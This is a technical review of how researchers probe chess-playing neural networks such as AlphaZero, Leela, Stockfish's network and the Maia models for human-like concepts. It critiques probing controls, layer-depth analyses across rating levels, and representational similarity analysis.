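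The researchers scored each probe on 30,000 positions that were not used to train it. For numerical concepts, the score is *r*², which is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the probe does no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the share of correct answers minus one, so guessing scores 0 and 90% correct scores 0.8.

McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every layer and at many points in a million steps of training, which gave a grid of scores for each concept. They call these grids what-when-where plots. Stockfish's overall score could barely be read from the network until about 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps on, *r*² exceeded 0.75 after the tenth layer. Scores for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run produced much the same pattern.

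Probes for whether the opponent threatens immediate checkmate kept improving with depth throughout the network, which suggests that the network calculates at least one move ahead. Some of the improvement with depth reflects AlphaZero's design. Each layer combines information only from nearby squares, so it takes several layers to represent a bishop's effect on a distant square.

Probes for threats and for Stockfish's material score (the value of each side's pieces) did well in an early layer of the trained network but much worse in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

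### What Kramnik saw in the games

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, looked at 100 games from each of three matches between earlier and later versions of AlphaZero. Before he saw any of the study's other results, he described how the versions differed.

He found that after 16,000 training steps, AlphaZero valued pieces only crudely and lost material in complicated exchanges. This problem was largely gone by 32,000 steps. The version from 64,000 steps was better mainly at evaluating king safety, and by 128,000 steps AlphaZero predicted much more reliably which attacks would succeed.

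AlphaZero's evaluations changed in a similar order. McGrath and colleagues used six of Stockfish's scores to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win, and tracked the weight of each score through training. Material began to count at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 and beyond. Kramnik had judged only the games, so two quite different methods agreed. But a strong player comparing any two engines of unequal strength might well mention king safety, and none of the three matches paired equally strong versions as a control.

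Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. In a test of this idea, successive versions played 1,000 games from ten sharp openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123, respectively. These differences are small, and the quiet openings also led to more draws, which would narrow any measured gap in strength between versions.

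### Whose king safety?

A probe can fail because the label is poor. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, probed the small neural network that newer versions of Stockfish use to evaluate positions. The king-safety score from Stockfish's earlier hand-written formula matched the network poorly, but replacing that formula with the network had immediately made Stockfish 80 Elo points stronger.

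Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the formula and the network favoured opposite sides. The formula often exaggerated the danger of an immediate attack on the king by a rook or queen, while the network evaluated such attacks more realistically. They concluded that the network had learned its own, better way to assess king safety. A researcher who had only the probe's score might have decided that the network had no concept of king safety. Researchers still use the old formula as a source of labels. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) takes its concepts for Leela Chess Zero from Stockfish 8.

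The probes' errors on AlphaZero suggest a similar mismatch. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's overall score. In 12 of these, the prediction was far too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for a half-finished exchange because the engine's search will play it out, whereas AlphaZero's network does need to account for it.

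A probe's high accuracy can also mislead about how much a concept contributes to a network's play. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, trained versions of Stockfish's network without the positions that would teach a particular concept, such as those where only one player has both bishops. Each version then played 9,000 games against the normal one. The version without bishop-pair positions lost 21.7 Elo points, and the version without knight-pair positions lost 10.0, although probes read the two concepts about equally well from the normal network. Across six concepts, the accuracy of linear probes correlated with the loss of strength at 0.69. The fall in accuracy from the normal network to the retrained one correlated more strongly, at 0.83, though six concepts are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

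### Could the probe have learned the concept itself?

A network might compute a concept, or it might only contain information from which the probe learns to compute it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed distinguishing these cases with control tasks, which replace the real labels with meaningless ones that a probe can get right only by learning them itself.

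Their probes predicted words' parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
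|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task. But the neural-network probe learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still defines selectivity the same way.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that selectivity can also be low because the model's activations carry information about the random labels. ELMo's activations, for example, usually reveal which word is present, and the random label depends only on the word. One probe in the study reached 74.48% on such a control, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

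McGrath and colleagues partly answer the control-task objection. They used linear probes, the most selective type in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, and compared each probe with one fitted to the raw board. Their control with random numbers is weaker than it looks, because every position got its own random number and no position occurred twice, so even a very powerful probe could not have used what it learned during fitting to predict the numbers for the test positions. Hewitt and Liang's random labels recur, so a powerful probe can learn them. A chess equivalent might assign a random yes or no to each combination of the two kings' squares, since many combinations recur across games.

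The comparison across training is better evidence because the type of probe, the positions and the labels stay the same while the network changes. The probe's own ability therefore can't explain why scores jump after 32,000 steps.

Comparisons between layers are less reliable. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that the probe uses this information. An early layer can therefore score higher without representing the concept any better.

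### Do deeper layers become "alien"?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, mainly found that probing accuracy falls with depth in the network. They probed a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. A transformer treats its input as a sequence of units, or tokens, and lets each token draw on the others. Here, 79 tokens represent a position and a move.

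The labels came from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 positions that experts chose to illustrate strategic ideas. Lomasov and colleagues used six of these ideas, including the knight outpost, a square deep in enemy territory where a knight is hard to drive away.

They also wanted to test the network where memorised openings would not help. In the variant Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, but the aims of the game stay the same. Experts rated above 2200 Elo annotated 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept.

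Lomasov and colleagues tried three probes. The first is a concept vector, a direction in the activations along which positions with the concept should score higher than positions without it. The second, logistic regression, adds a cut-off and classifies each position separately. Both use only the token for the move that the network chose. The third, a small neural network, uses all 79 tokens. The table gives the accuracy of the first two probes after fitting to standard positions.

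| Concept | Concept vector: standard | Concept vector: Chess960 | Logistic regression: standard | Logistic regression: Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
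| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |

The neural-network probe scored lowest, with 57% to 67% on standard positions and 52% to 59% on Chess960. Concept vectors scored highest, but on an easier task. They have no cut-off for classifying a single position, so they can only rank a position with the concept against one without it. If the scores for positions with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width, ranking 85% of pairs correctly corresponds to classifying about 77% of single positions correctly.

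Accuracy also fell sharply with depth, from about 85% in the early layers to typically between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would give 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do, while the deeper ones drift towards "alien" representations. The fall is too large and consistent to be due to chance, but more ordinary explanations are possible.

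One possible explanation for the decline in accuracy with depth is that the early probes were reading the move. The token that two of the probes use starts out as a code for the chosen move, and the early layers have had little opportunity to transform it. If that move pushes the g-pawn, a probe for "advancing the f, g or h pawns" can succeed by identifying the move, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes could identify a word. The results fit this explanation: with all three probes, the four concepts that name a type of piece scored higher on standard positions than centre control and open lines, which don't. Lomasov and colleagues report no control task. Assigning a random label to each possible move would provide one. If accuracy on those labels also fell with depth, the decline would have little to do with human concepts.

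The information may also still be there but no longer be linear. Pálsson and Björnsson trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a small middle layer and then rebuilds it. Their network compressed a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and rebuilt it with 99.7% accuracy. During training, a linear probe on the middle layer got worse at detecting whether White had a queen, even though the rebuilt position showed this more and more reliably. The information must have passed through the middle layer, and a neural-network probe detected it better than the linear probe did.

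Lomasov and colleagues' neural-network probe also lost accuracy with depth, which counts against this explanation. But it was the weakest of the three from the start, so it may have been a poor probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives a more convincing comparison, using small networks trained on artificial sequence tasks. The linear and non-linear probes mostly agreed (96.1% and 96.9% in one layer), and where the linear probe did badly, the non-linear one generally did no better.

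Deeper layers may also do more to choose a move than to describe the position. Lin and colleagues found that in Leela, the features influencing a move become concentrated on the squares where it starts and ends, almost completely by the last layer. This fits Leela's design, because the network computes each move's score from those two squares.

Stockfish's material score, which adjusts the value of pieces to the position, became harder to read in AlphaZero's late layers. The difference in plain piece values, counting a pawn as one and a queen as nine, became easier to read with depth. A researcher who tested only Stockfish's score would have seen a human concept fade and missed that a simpler one was getting clearer.

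### What the fall on Chess960 means

Lomasov and colleagues describe a 10% to 20% drop in accuracy on Chess960 and take it as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. Their results show a smaller effect, with accuracy falling by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the six concepts and three probes, an average of 7.6. Even as a share of the original accuracy, the falls range from 2% to 15%.

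With 40 positions per concept, falls of this size are hard to measure. If a test used 40 positions with the concept and 40 without, an accuracy of 72% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Still, accuracy fell for all six concepts, so some of the decline is probably real.

A probe fitted to standard positions could fail on Chess960 even if the network represents the concept there. The probe may rely on clues that usually accompany the concept in standard chess, such as a typical arrangement of pawns, and these may be missing in Chess960. Fitting new probes to Chess960 positions should show whether the network represents the concept, but only 240 positions were available, against 1,024 activations per token. The resulting probes were erratic and often less accurate than those fitted to standard chess. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that the positions are inherently harder for the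 network, but a shortage of examples would have the same effect.

A test of play gives mixed evidence on how much such networks memorise. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar transformer, also with 270 million parameters. It chose a legal move from Chess960 starting positions 96% of the time, although it wasn't restricted to legal moves. Its move was among Stockfish's ten best 89% of the time, compared with 94% on ordinary test positions. It matched Stockfish's first choice much less often (23% against 56%), but opening positions usually offer several good moves. The network was weaker than search-based engines at full games of Chess960, but the gap was smaller against players on the website Lichess. Memorised openings can't explain all of these results, though the network clearly adapts its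 strategy to unfamiliar positions less well than it follows the rules in them.

### Features checked against written rules

Lin and colleagues trained transcoders on Leela instead of fitting probes. Each of Leela's 15 layers has 16,384 transcoder features, 30 of which are active on any one square. They also built an equal number of features for attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. In Leela, each token stands for a square. They used written rules to check the features' labels, and the table gives further results from those checks.

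| Rule for the squares where the feature is active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy piece that one's own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square where the network's preferred move ends | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Square that one's own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Square that an enemy rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
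| Square of the same colour as one's own king's | 100% | 8.6% |
| Square where the network's preferred move starts | 88.0% | 1.7% |

High precision means more when few squares fit the rule. Only one square in 64 is the end point of the preferred move, so a precision of 99.2% is impressive. Half the board has the same colour as the king's square, so a feature active at random would reach 50% precision for that label. The king's-colour feature is also inactive on more than nine in ten squares of the right colour, so some condition missing from the label determines when it is active. Lin and colleagues think recall is low because several features share one concept. Combining the features with the same label would test this, since together they should cover most of the matching squares if Lin and colleagues are right.

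Because nobody fits a probe to the labels, the control-task objection doesn't apply in its original form. But the researchers chose each rule after seeing the feature, and they chose which features to present. Their full list of 21, out of roughly 490,000, proves that features matching players' concepts exist, but not that they are common. *Chessformer* (2026), a study of a different chess transformer, comes closer to a fair sample because it annotates the first 20 features in every layer, and the features are in arbitrary order. However, its labels are based on the positions that activate each feature most strongly, with no written rule to test them. Applying Lin and colleagues' rules to a sample like *Chessformer*'s would show what share of a network's features match concepts that players name.

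The three chess players rated transcoder features as more consistent than single neurons, with attention features in between at 3.73 out of 5. They also rated how complex each pattern looked, giving transcoder features 2.25 and neurons 1.45. So the transcoder features didn't seem more consistent merely because they responded to simpler things.

Lin and colleagues tested whether Leela uses such features by changing them in a position where White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. Leela gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. A black rook defends the neighbouring square g7 but not h7. When the researchers copied the activity of the rook-defence feature from g7 to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, as expected if the label is right and the network now treats the h7 pawn as defended.

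Another feature in the same position detects the player's own pawns, with 100% precision and recall. It was active on a white pawn at g2 that has no bearing on the checkmate. Switching the feature off at g2 raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%, and taking the pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues traced the effect to features for threats against White's own queen and king, and concluded that Leela weighted defence too heavily. The label "own pawn" was accurate, but no player would have guessed from it that this pawn was keeping Leela from a checkmate in one move.

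## Do networks change with playing strength as people do?

Strong chess players recall larger groups of pieces than weak players, overlook less and find good moves sooner. If a network's concepts resemble a player's, some of the same things should change as the network plays better. This is a harder test than looking for features that match the tactics players name, such as forks, because a network could have all of those features and still show none of these changes.

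### Networks that imitate players of a chosen strength

Answering this question requires networks that play at different strengths. McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero at different stages of its training, but a half-trained network doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes as a human beginner. The Maia networks are closer to human players because researchers trained them to predict the moves that people of a given rating played.

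Microsoft's *The human side of AI for chess* describes the first version of Maia, a set of nine separate networks, one for each Elo level from 1100 to 1900. Each is a modified copy of Leela trained on human games instead of self-play. Separate networks are hard to compare because two networks trained on different games can differ internally for reasons unrelated to skill. Their predictions were also erratic from level to level. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, found that the probability of the correct move rose steadily with level in only about 1% of positions. It did so in 27% of positions for their own Maia-2, a single network that takes the player's rating as an input.

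Maia-3, which *Chessformer* introduced, also takes ratings as an input. It represents a rating *k* as a mixture of two lists of 128 numbers that it learned in training, one for weak play and one for strong:

*e*(*k*) = *γ* × weak + (1 − *γ*) × strong, where *γ* = (5000 − *k*)/5000

For a player rated 700, *γ* is 0.86, so the mixture is 86% weak and 14% strong. At 2500, it is half weak and half strong. The network attaches this mixture, and another for the opponent's rating, to each of the 64 squares. Its weights are the same at every rating, so if a researcher enters one board at two ratings, any difference comes from the rating. The largest version of Maia-3 correctly predicts a person's move 57.1% of the time.

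The Chessformer researchers looked for concepts by training a transcoder on two middle layers of an earlier version of Maia-3. A club player would recognise many of their labels, such as an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, a square where a knight can give check, and a king in danger of checkmate on its back row. One feature picks out a useful square for a knight in positions from the Queen's Gambit opening. They label 38 features, six of them as not interpretable. They did not report how any feature changes with the rating, so the labels don't show whether the network's concepts develop as people's do.

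### Are concepts easier to read at higher ratings?

A 2026 study, *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines*, applied methods like those used on AlphaZero to networks that imitate players of different strengths. Many concepts were easier to decode in networks that imitated stronger players. Simple concepts were easiest to decode in early layers, while complex ones emerged later. Only the first result bears on skill, because we'd expect the second in almost any network that builds complex concepts out of simple ones.

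Tang and colleagues found that the effect of skill depends on the concept. In Maia-2, probes for Stockfish's overall score became more accurate as the rating setting rose, but probes for whether a player has both bishops or can capture the enemy queen did not. This resembles human skill, since a beginner can count bishops as well as a master but can't judge a position as well. However, Maia-2 uses the rating only after its first layers have processed the board, and probes for Stockfish's score were more accurate just before that point than after it. So the network seems to compute one good evaluation for all ratings and then lose part of it, with a greater loss at low ratings. Tang and colleagues suggest that this may be an adjustment for human imperfection.

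Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested whether Maia-2 contains less information when set to a low rating. They used positions where it blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones, and probed for 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. Average probe accuracy stayed near 96% at all 11 rating settings, and for a typical concept the standard deviation across settings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes fitted at one setting also worked well at the others. At low ratings, the probes could usually detect from the activations that a piece was under attack, but the network still chose a move that lost it.

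Next, the researchers froze all but the final layer, which turns activations into move scores, and retrained that layer to pick the best move, separately for each of 71 concepts. At settings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest setting.

The retraining may have caused part of this improvement. Each new layer learned only from positions that involved one concept, so it could have learned to act on that concept whenever possible. The new layers did indeed do worse than the original on positions about other concepts, at all but the lowest settings. But a layer this simple can only reweight the activations it receives, so those activations must already have contained most of the information needed to find the right move.

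People seem to differ from Maia-2 in how they change with playing strength. In Chase and Simon's recall task, weaker players apparently took in less of the position to begin with. Maia-2 always receives the whole board and uses the same weights for all ratings. It must compute whatever it needs to predict strong players' moves, and nothing in its training discourages the same computation at low settings. Maia-2 at a low setting is therefore more like a strong player guessing what a beginner will do than like a beginner.

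These results are compatible with concepts becoming easier to decode at higher ratings. Jiao and colleagues tested only concepts that follow directly from the current board, whereas an overall evaluation also depends on what could happen next. Separate networks, like the first Maias, could also differ from a shared one, because a network that predicts only the moves of 1100-rated players can do so without concepts that those players ignore.

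### A prediction that failed

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied where Maia-3 computes a move and whether that location changes with the rating. When he began the project in mid-2026, he expected tactics to appear in earlier layers at higher ratings, citing de Groot and Chase and Simon for the view that experts represent the board differently rather than search more. He also expected features to become sparser.

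He mostly studied forks of the king and queen, which win the queen because the opponent has to deal with the check first. Each of Maia-3's eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, has 16 attention heads, which are units that move information between squares. Litman removed the heads one at a time (an ablation) and recorded how much the fork's logit changed. A logit is the raw score that the network gives a move before it converts all the scores into probabilities. If *m* is the size of the change caused by removing a head, ignoring its sign, and *ℓ* is the number of the head's layer, then

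centre of mass = (sum of *ℓ* × *m* over all 128 heads) / (sum of *m* over all 128 heads)

This is an average layer number in which heads count for more if removing them makes a bigger difference. Suppose that only two heads matter, one in layer 2 and one in layer 5 (the numbers are invented):

| Rating | Change without the layer 2 head | Change without the layer 5 head | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
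| 700 | 0.6 | 0.2 | (1.2 + 1.0)/0.8 = 2.75 |
| 2500 | 0.6 | 1.0 | (1.2 + 5.0)/1.6 = 3.88 |

The centre of mass moves more than a layer deeper, even though the early head does exactly as much as before.

Litman collected 500 forks for each of four pieces and measured them at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. The table covers the positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every rating. The last two columns add up his figures for each step of 100 points.

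| Forking piece | Positions | Layers deeper, 700 to 2500 | Of this, 700 to 1100 | Of this, 1800 to 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Bishop | 243 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Knight | 368 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Rook | 238 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

For all four pieces, the centre of mass moved deeper at each of the 18 steps, the opposite of the direction he had predicted. Shuffling the ratings within each position 1,000 times produced no comparable shift, so the movement was not due to chance.

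The real heads behave rather like the invented ones. A head in layer 2 contributes about the same amount to forks at every rating. For knight forks, two heads in layers 5 and 7 become four to eight times more important and end up contributing 30% of the total. The average depth increases mainly because late heads contribute more, not because early work moves to later layers.

The prediction was about when a tactic appears, which the centre of mass doesn't measure. The centre of mass could move later even if a fork appeared as early as before, or earlier, because later heads could add more to its score. Litman's second measure comes closer. It uses the logit lens, which applies the network's last step to the activations partway through, to find the score the fork would get if the network stopped there. This score also passed 75% of its final value later at higher ratings.

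But if late heads raise the final score at high ratings, they raise the 75% mark too. Suppose a fork's score after four layers is 3.2 at both ratings, and its final score is 4 at the weak setting and 6 at the strong one. Only the weak setting has passed 75% of its final score, although the two scores are still the same. The fixed cut-off he used in his first analysis of forks would treat the two settings alike here. The prediction about depth failed on both measures he used, but neither tests exactly what he predicted. He has not reported a test of the prediction about sparsity.

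### What the controls rule out

Maia-3 usually gives a good move a higher probability when it imitates a stronger player, so the shift might only reflect the network's confidence in the move. Litman checked this with moves that become less likely as the rating rises, where greater confidence couldn't explain a shift. The probability of the best alternative to the fork fell from 13–15% to 6–9%, depending on the piece, but the move's centre of mass still moved 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper. Blunders that leave a piece to be captured for nothing also became less likely, and their centre of mass moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper.

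The same controls show that much of the shift is not specific to forks. Over all 500 positions, knight forks moved 0.85 layers deeper, and the network's best other move in the same positions moved 0.34 layers deeper, which leaves 0.51 layers specific to the fork. Even quiet moves, which neither capture nor threaten anything, moved deeper.

The results for blunders are also hard to interpret because the measure ignores the sign of each change. A head that lowers a move's score counts as much as one that raises it, so the late heads may be lowering the scores of blunders more at high ratings. Keeping the signs would show whether they are.

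### One result, two theories

Litman compared the deeper shift to van Opheusden and colleagues' finding that people plan further ahead as they improve, and noted that both changes went in the same direction. He did not mention his earlier prediction or de Groot.

A month earlier, Litman had used de Groot's work to interpret a different result. In a small version of Maia-3, one head in layer 5 seemed to detect knight forks. *Fork around and find out part 2* reported that removing this head made the network drop the fork as its first choice in 62 of 100 positions. *Fork around and find out part 3* (2026) then found that the head had almost no effect on forks by pawns. The head raised the scores of good knight moves and lowered those of bad ones, especially those that made no threat. Litman compared this with de Groot's masters, who he said stood out less for calculating deeply than for quickly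 dismissing bad moves.

Either comparison is reasonable by itself. The trouble is that studies of chess players and other learners offer a match for whatever the network might have done:

| As the rating rises, the work moves | Human finding that seems to match |
|---|---|
| To earlier layers | The strongest players often see a reasonable move within seconds |
| Nowhere | De Groot found no difference in how far ahead players looked |
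| To later layers | People learning four-in-a-row came to plan further ahead |

A researcher who picks the comparison after seeing the result can find one that fits whether or not the network resembles people. The original prediction was a real test because it could fail, and it did. The link to planning may still be right, but it is a new hypothesis that needs to be tested on new data.

It is less clear which idea the failure counts against, because the prediction combined a claim about people with an assumption that seeing something sooner corresponds to computing it in an earlier layer. Maia-3 runs through all eight layers for every move, so early recognition doesn't save it any time. Litman credits the Princeton professor Tom Griffiths with an engineering reason to expect the same direction, which is that the earlier a network computes a feature, the more layers are left to use it. That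 expectation doesn't depend on chess psychology, and it failed too. The result is therefore little evidence against chunking theory.

The ratings don't match well either. De Groot compared masters with players who were already good, while about half to two-thirds of the shift in Maia-3 came between ratings of 700 and 1100. Between 1800 and 2500 the shift was only 0.07 to 0.16 layers, and online ratings tend to be higher than official tournament ratings. People learning a new game are a better comparison for the low end of this range. This favours van Opheusden's study over de Groot's, but the study should be chosen before looking at the result.

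### Layers are not moves ahead

Planning depth is how many moves ahead a player considers, while network depth is how many computations a network performs in sequence. If each extra layer let the network look further ahead, the two would be linked, and a higher rating should shift the work across layers more for puzzles with longer solutions.

Litman's own results suggest that it doesn't. He took 350 Lichess puzzles of each type and measured how much further the centre of mass moved for the solution than for the network's best other move.

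| Type of puzzle | Extra layers deeper |
|---|---|
| Capture an undefended piece | 0.235 |
| Checkmate in one move | 0.154 |
| Checkmate in two | 0.098 |
| Checkmate in three | 0.115 |
| Long solution without checkmate | 0.097 |
| Sacrifice | 0.012 |

The margins of error for the three kinds of checkmate overlap, and the shift for sacrifices, which usually pay off only some moves later, is indistinguishable from zero. Capturing an undefended piece takes hardly any planning, yet those puzzles showed a larger shift than the checkmates or sacrifices. Litman concludes that a puzzle's difficulty doesn't predict the shift. He also cites Hu, Zhou and Zhang, who found that harder maths problems did not make a language model use deeper layers. The comparison with human planning correctly predicts the direction of the shift but not how it varies across puzzles.

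Leela's layers don't look like successive steps in a plan. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) applied the logit lens to each layer and found that playing strength rose steadily with depth. But some correct puzzle solutions appeared early and then disappeared, and the ranking of moves stayed poorly correlated with the final one. This doesn't rule out planning, since a person searching further ahead can also drop a good move, but it means we can't treat each layer as looking one move further ahead.

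A researcher could measure planning in a network more directly by trying to read from Maia-3's activations the moves expected two, three or four turns later. Jenner and colleagues found evidence that Leela looks ahead. If the later moves became readable in Maia-3 only at higher ratings, that would be much closer to what van Opheusden and colleagues measured in people. The probes would need testing on positions where the later moves can't be predicted from the next one.

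### The problem with learning from human games

Maia-3 was trained on the moves of people at every rating, so if it plays forks better at 2500 than at 700, that is because people do. Features that match players' vocabulary are therefore weaker evidence in Maia-3 than in AlphaZero, which was trained without human games.

Training on human moves doesn't make every comparison circular, because the training data did not include what players remembered, where they looked or which positions they thought were alike. The training makes it more likely, but doesn't guarantee, that Maia-3 at a rating of 1200 would treat as similar the positions that 1200-rated players think are alike.

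A rating setting also represents a population of players rather than one person. Weak players choose different moves in the same position, and *Chessformer* suggests that this inconsistency limits prediction accuracy at low and intermediate levels to around 50%. At a rating of 700, Maia-3 has to spread its probabilities over the moves of many beginners. If half of them missed a fork completely and the other half saw it at once, the network would give the fork a middling probability, and its activations might match neither group.

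### What to fix in advance

A better test would settle several things before anyone runs the network:

1. The human finding, the strength of the players it comes from, and the reason it should apply to a network. "Experts see more" predicts nothing about layers until someone explains the connection.
2. The measure and its cut-off, since a fixed score and a share of the final score can give different answers.
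3. The network, the positions and the range of ratings.
4. The smallest change that counts, beyond any change in comparison moves. With hundreds of positions, Litman could detect shifts of about a hundredth of a layer, which may mean nothing for how the network plays.
5. The result that would count against the theory, and a rival theory that predicts it.

In chunking theory, stronger players describe a real position with fewer, larger units but have little advantage on a scrambled board. The related prediction about sparsity is untested. To test it, a researcher could train one transcoder on Maia-3 across all ratings and count how many features it takes to rebuild 90% of the pieces. The prediction might be that this number falls by at least a fifth between ratings of 1200 and 2200 on real boards, and by less than half as much on scrambled ones. If the number stayed level on both, the prediction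 would have failed.

Jiao and colleagues' results make that failure quite likely, because a network that keeps the same information at every rating may also store it in the same way. The nine original Maias would be a fairer test of chunking theory, since each learned from players at one level. The researcher would then have to train several copies at each level to measure how much networks differ for reasons other than skill.

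## How does representational similarity analysis compare experts with networks?

It is hard to compare a chess player's brain with a network part by part, because a brain scanner records thousands of small blocks of tissue, a network has thousands of units, and nobody knows which block should correspond to which unit. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed checking whether the two systems treat the same pairs of items as alike, which doesn't require matching their parts.

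### From responses to matrices

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has four steps:

1. Choose a set of items, such as chess positions, and present the same ones to both systems.
2. Record each system's response to each item as a list of numbers. For a network, these can be the activations in one layer.
3. Within each system, compute the distance between the responses to every pair of items. The table of these distances is the system's dissimilarity matrix.
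4. Correlate the two matrices.

If *x* and *y* are a system's responses to two items, two common choices of distance are

correlation distance = 1 − *r*(*x*, *y*)

Euclidean distance = √[(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + …]

where *r* is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The correlation distance ignores how strong the responses are overall and compares only their patterns. Distances can also come from behaviour, such as how different people judge two items to be or how often they confuse them.

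For the last step, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend comparing only the order of the distances, because a brain scan may stretch some distances more than others. One measure of this is Kendall's tau-a:

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D* + *T*)

*C* counts the pairs of matrix entries in which the same entry is larger for both systems, *D* counts the pairs in which the order is reversed, and *T* counts ties. The result ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed orders.

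### An example with four positions

Suppose White can force checkmate with a rook in one position and with a knight in another. Each has a near-copy in which a single pawn prevents the mate. An expert rates how different each pair of positions is, from 0 to 10. The network layer has only two units, with these activations (all the numbers are invented):

| Position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
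| Rook mate | 1 | 1 |
| Rook near-copy | 1 | 3 |
| Knight mate | 7 | 1 |
| Knight near-copy | 7 | 4 |

The Euclidean distance between the two near-copies is √[(1 − 7)² + (3 − 4)²] = √37, or about 6.1. The same calculation for the other pairs completes the network's matrix.

| Pair | What they share | Expert | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook mate and knight mate | Mate is possible | 1 | 6.0 |
| Rook near-copy and knight near-copy | Mate is not possible | 2 | 6.1 |
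| Rook mate and its near-copy | Layout | 7 | 2.0 |
| Knight mate and its near-copy | Layout | 8 | 3.0 |
| Rook near-copy and knight mate | Neither | 9 | 6.3 |
| Rook mate and knight near-copy | Neither | 10 | 6.7 |

The six distances form 15 pairs. The expert and the network order 11 pairs the same way and four the opposite way, so *τ* is (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. This moderate score is misleading because the expert groups the positions by whether there is a mate, while the network groups them by layout. They agree mainly that positions that differ in both mate and layout are furthest apart.

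### Chance and the noise ceiling

A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a correlation this high. The researcher shuffles the position labels in one matrix, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this many times. The researcher has to shuffle whole positions rather than individual distances, because all the distances from one position depend on the same response.

Four positions can be arranged in 24 ways. Six of these, including the original, give a *τ* of at least 0.47, so the *p*-value is 6/24, or 0.25. Even a perfect match would have a *p*-value of 1/24, or about 0.04. Nili and colleagues say the test needs at least seven items, and their software requires 20.

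A significant result also says nothing about how good the match is. People's matrices differ from one another, partly because of measurement noise, so no network could match all of them perfectly. The noise ceiling estimates the best average correlation that any model could reach. If *D*ₛ is the matrix of person *s*, its two bounds are

upper bound = average over *s* of *r*(*D*ₛ, average matrix of everyone)

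lower bound = average over *s* of *r*(*D*ₛ, average matrix of everyone except *s*)

The upper bound is too high because the average includes each person's own noise. The lower bound is too low because it uses an average of only a limited number of other people. If experts' matrices gave a ceiling of 0.30 to 0.38, a network that reached 0.31 would fit them about as well as can be measured with those data. If the ceiling were 0.80, the same 0.31 would leave most of the structure unexplained.

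Researchers usually want their result to hold for other players and other positions too. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, estimate how much a result would vary if both were replaced:

total variance ≈ variance from people + variance from items + variance from noise

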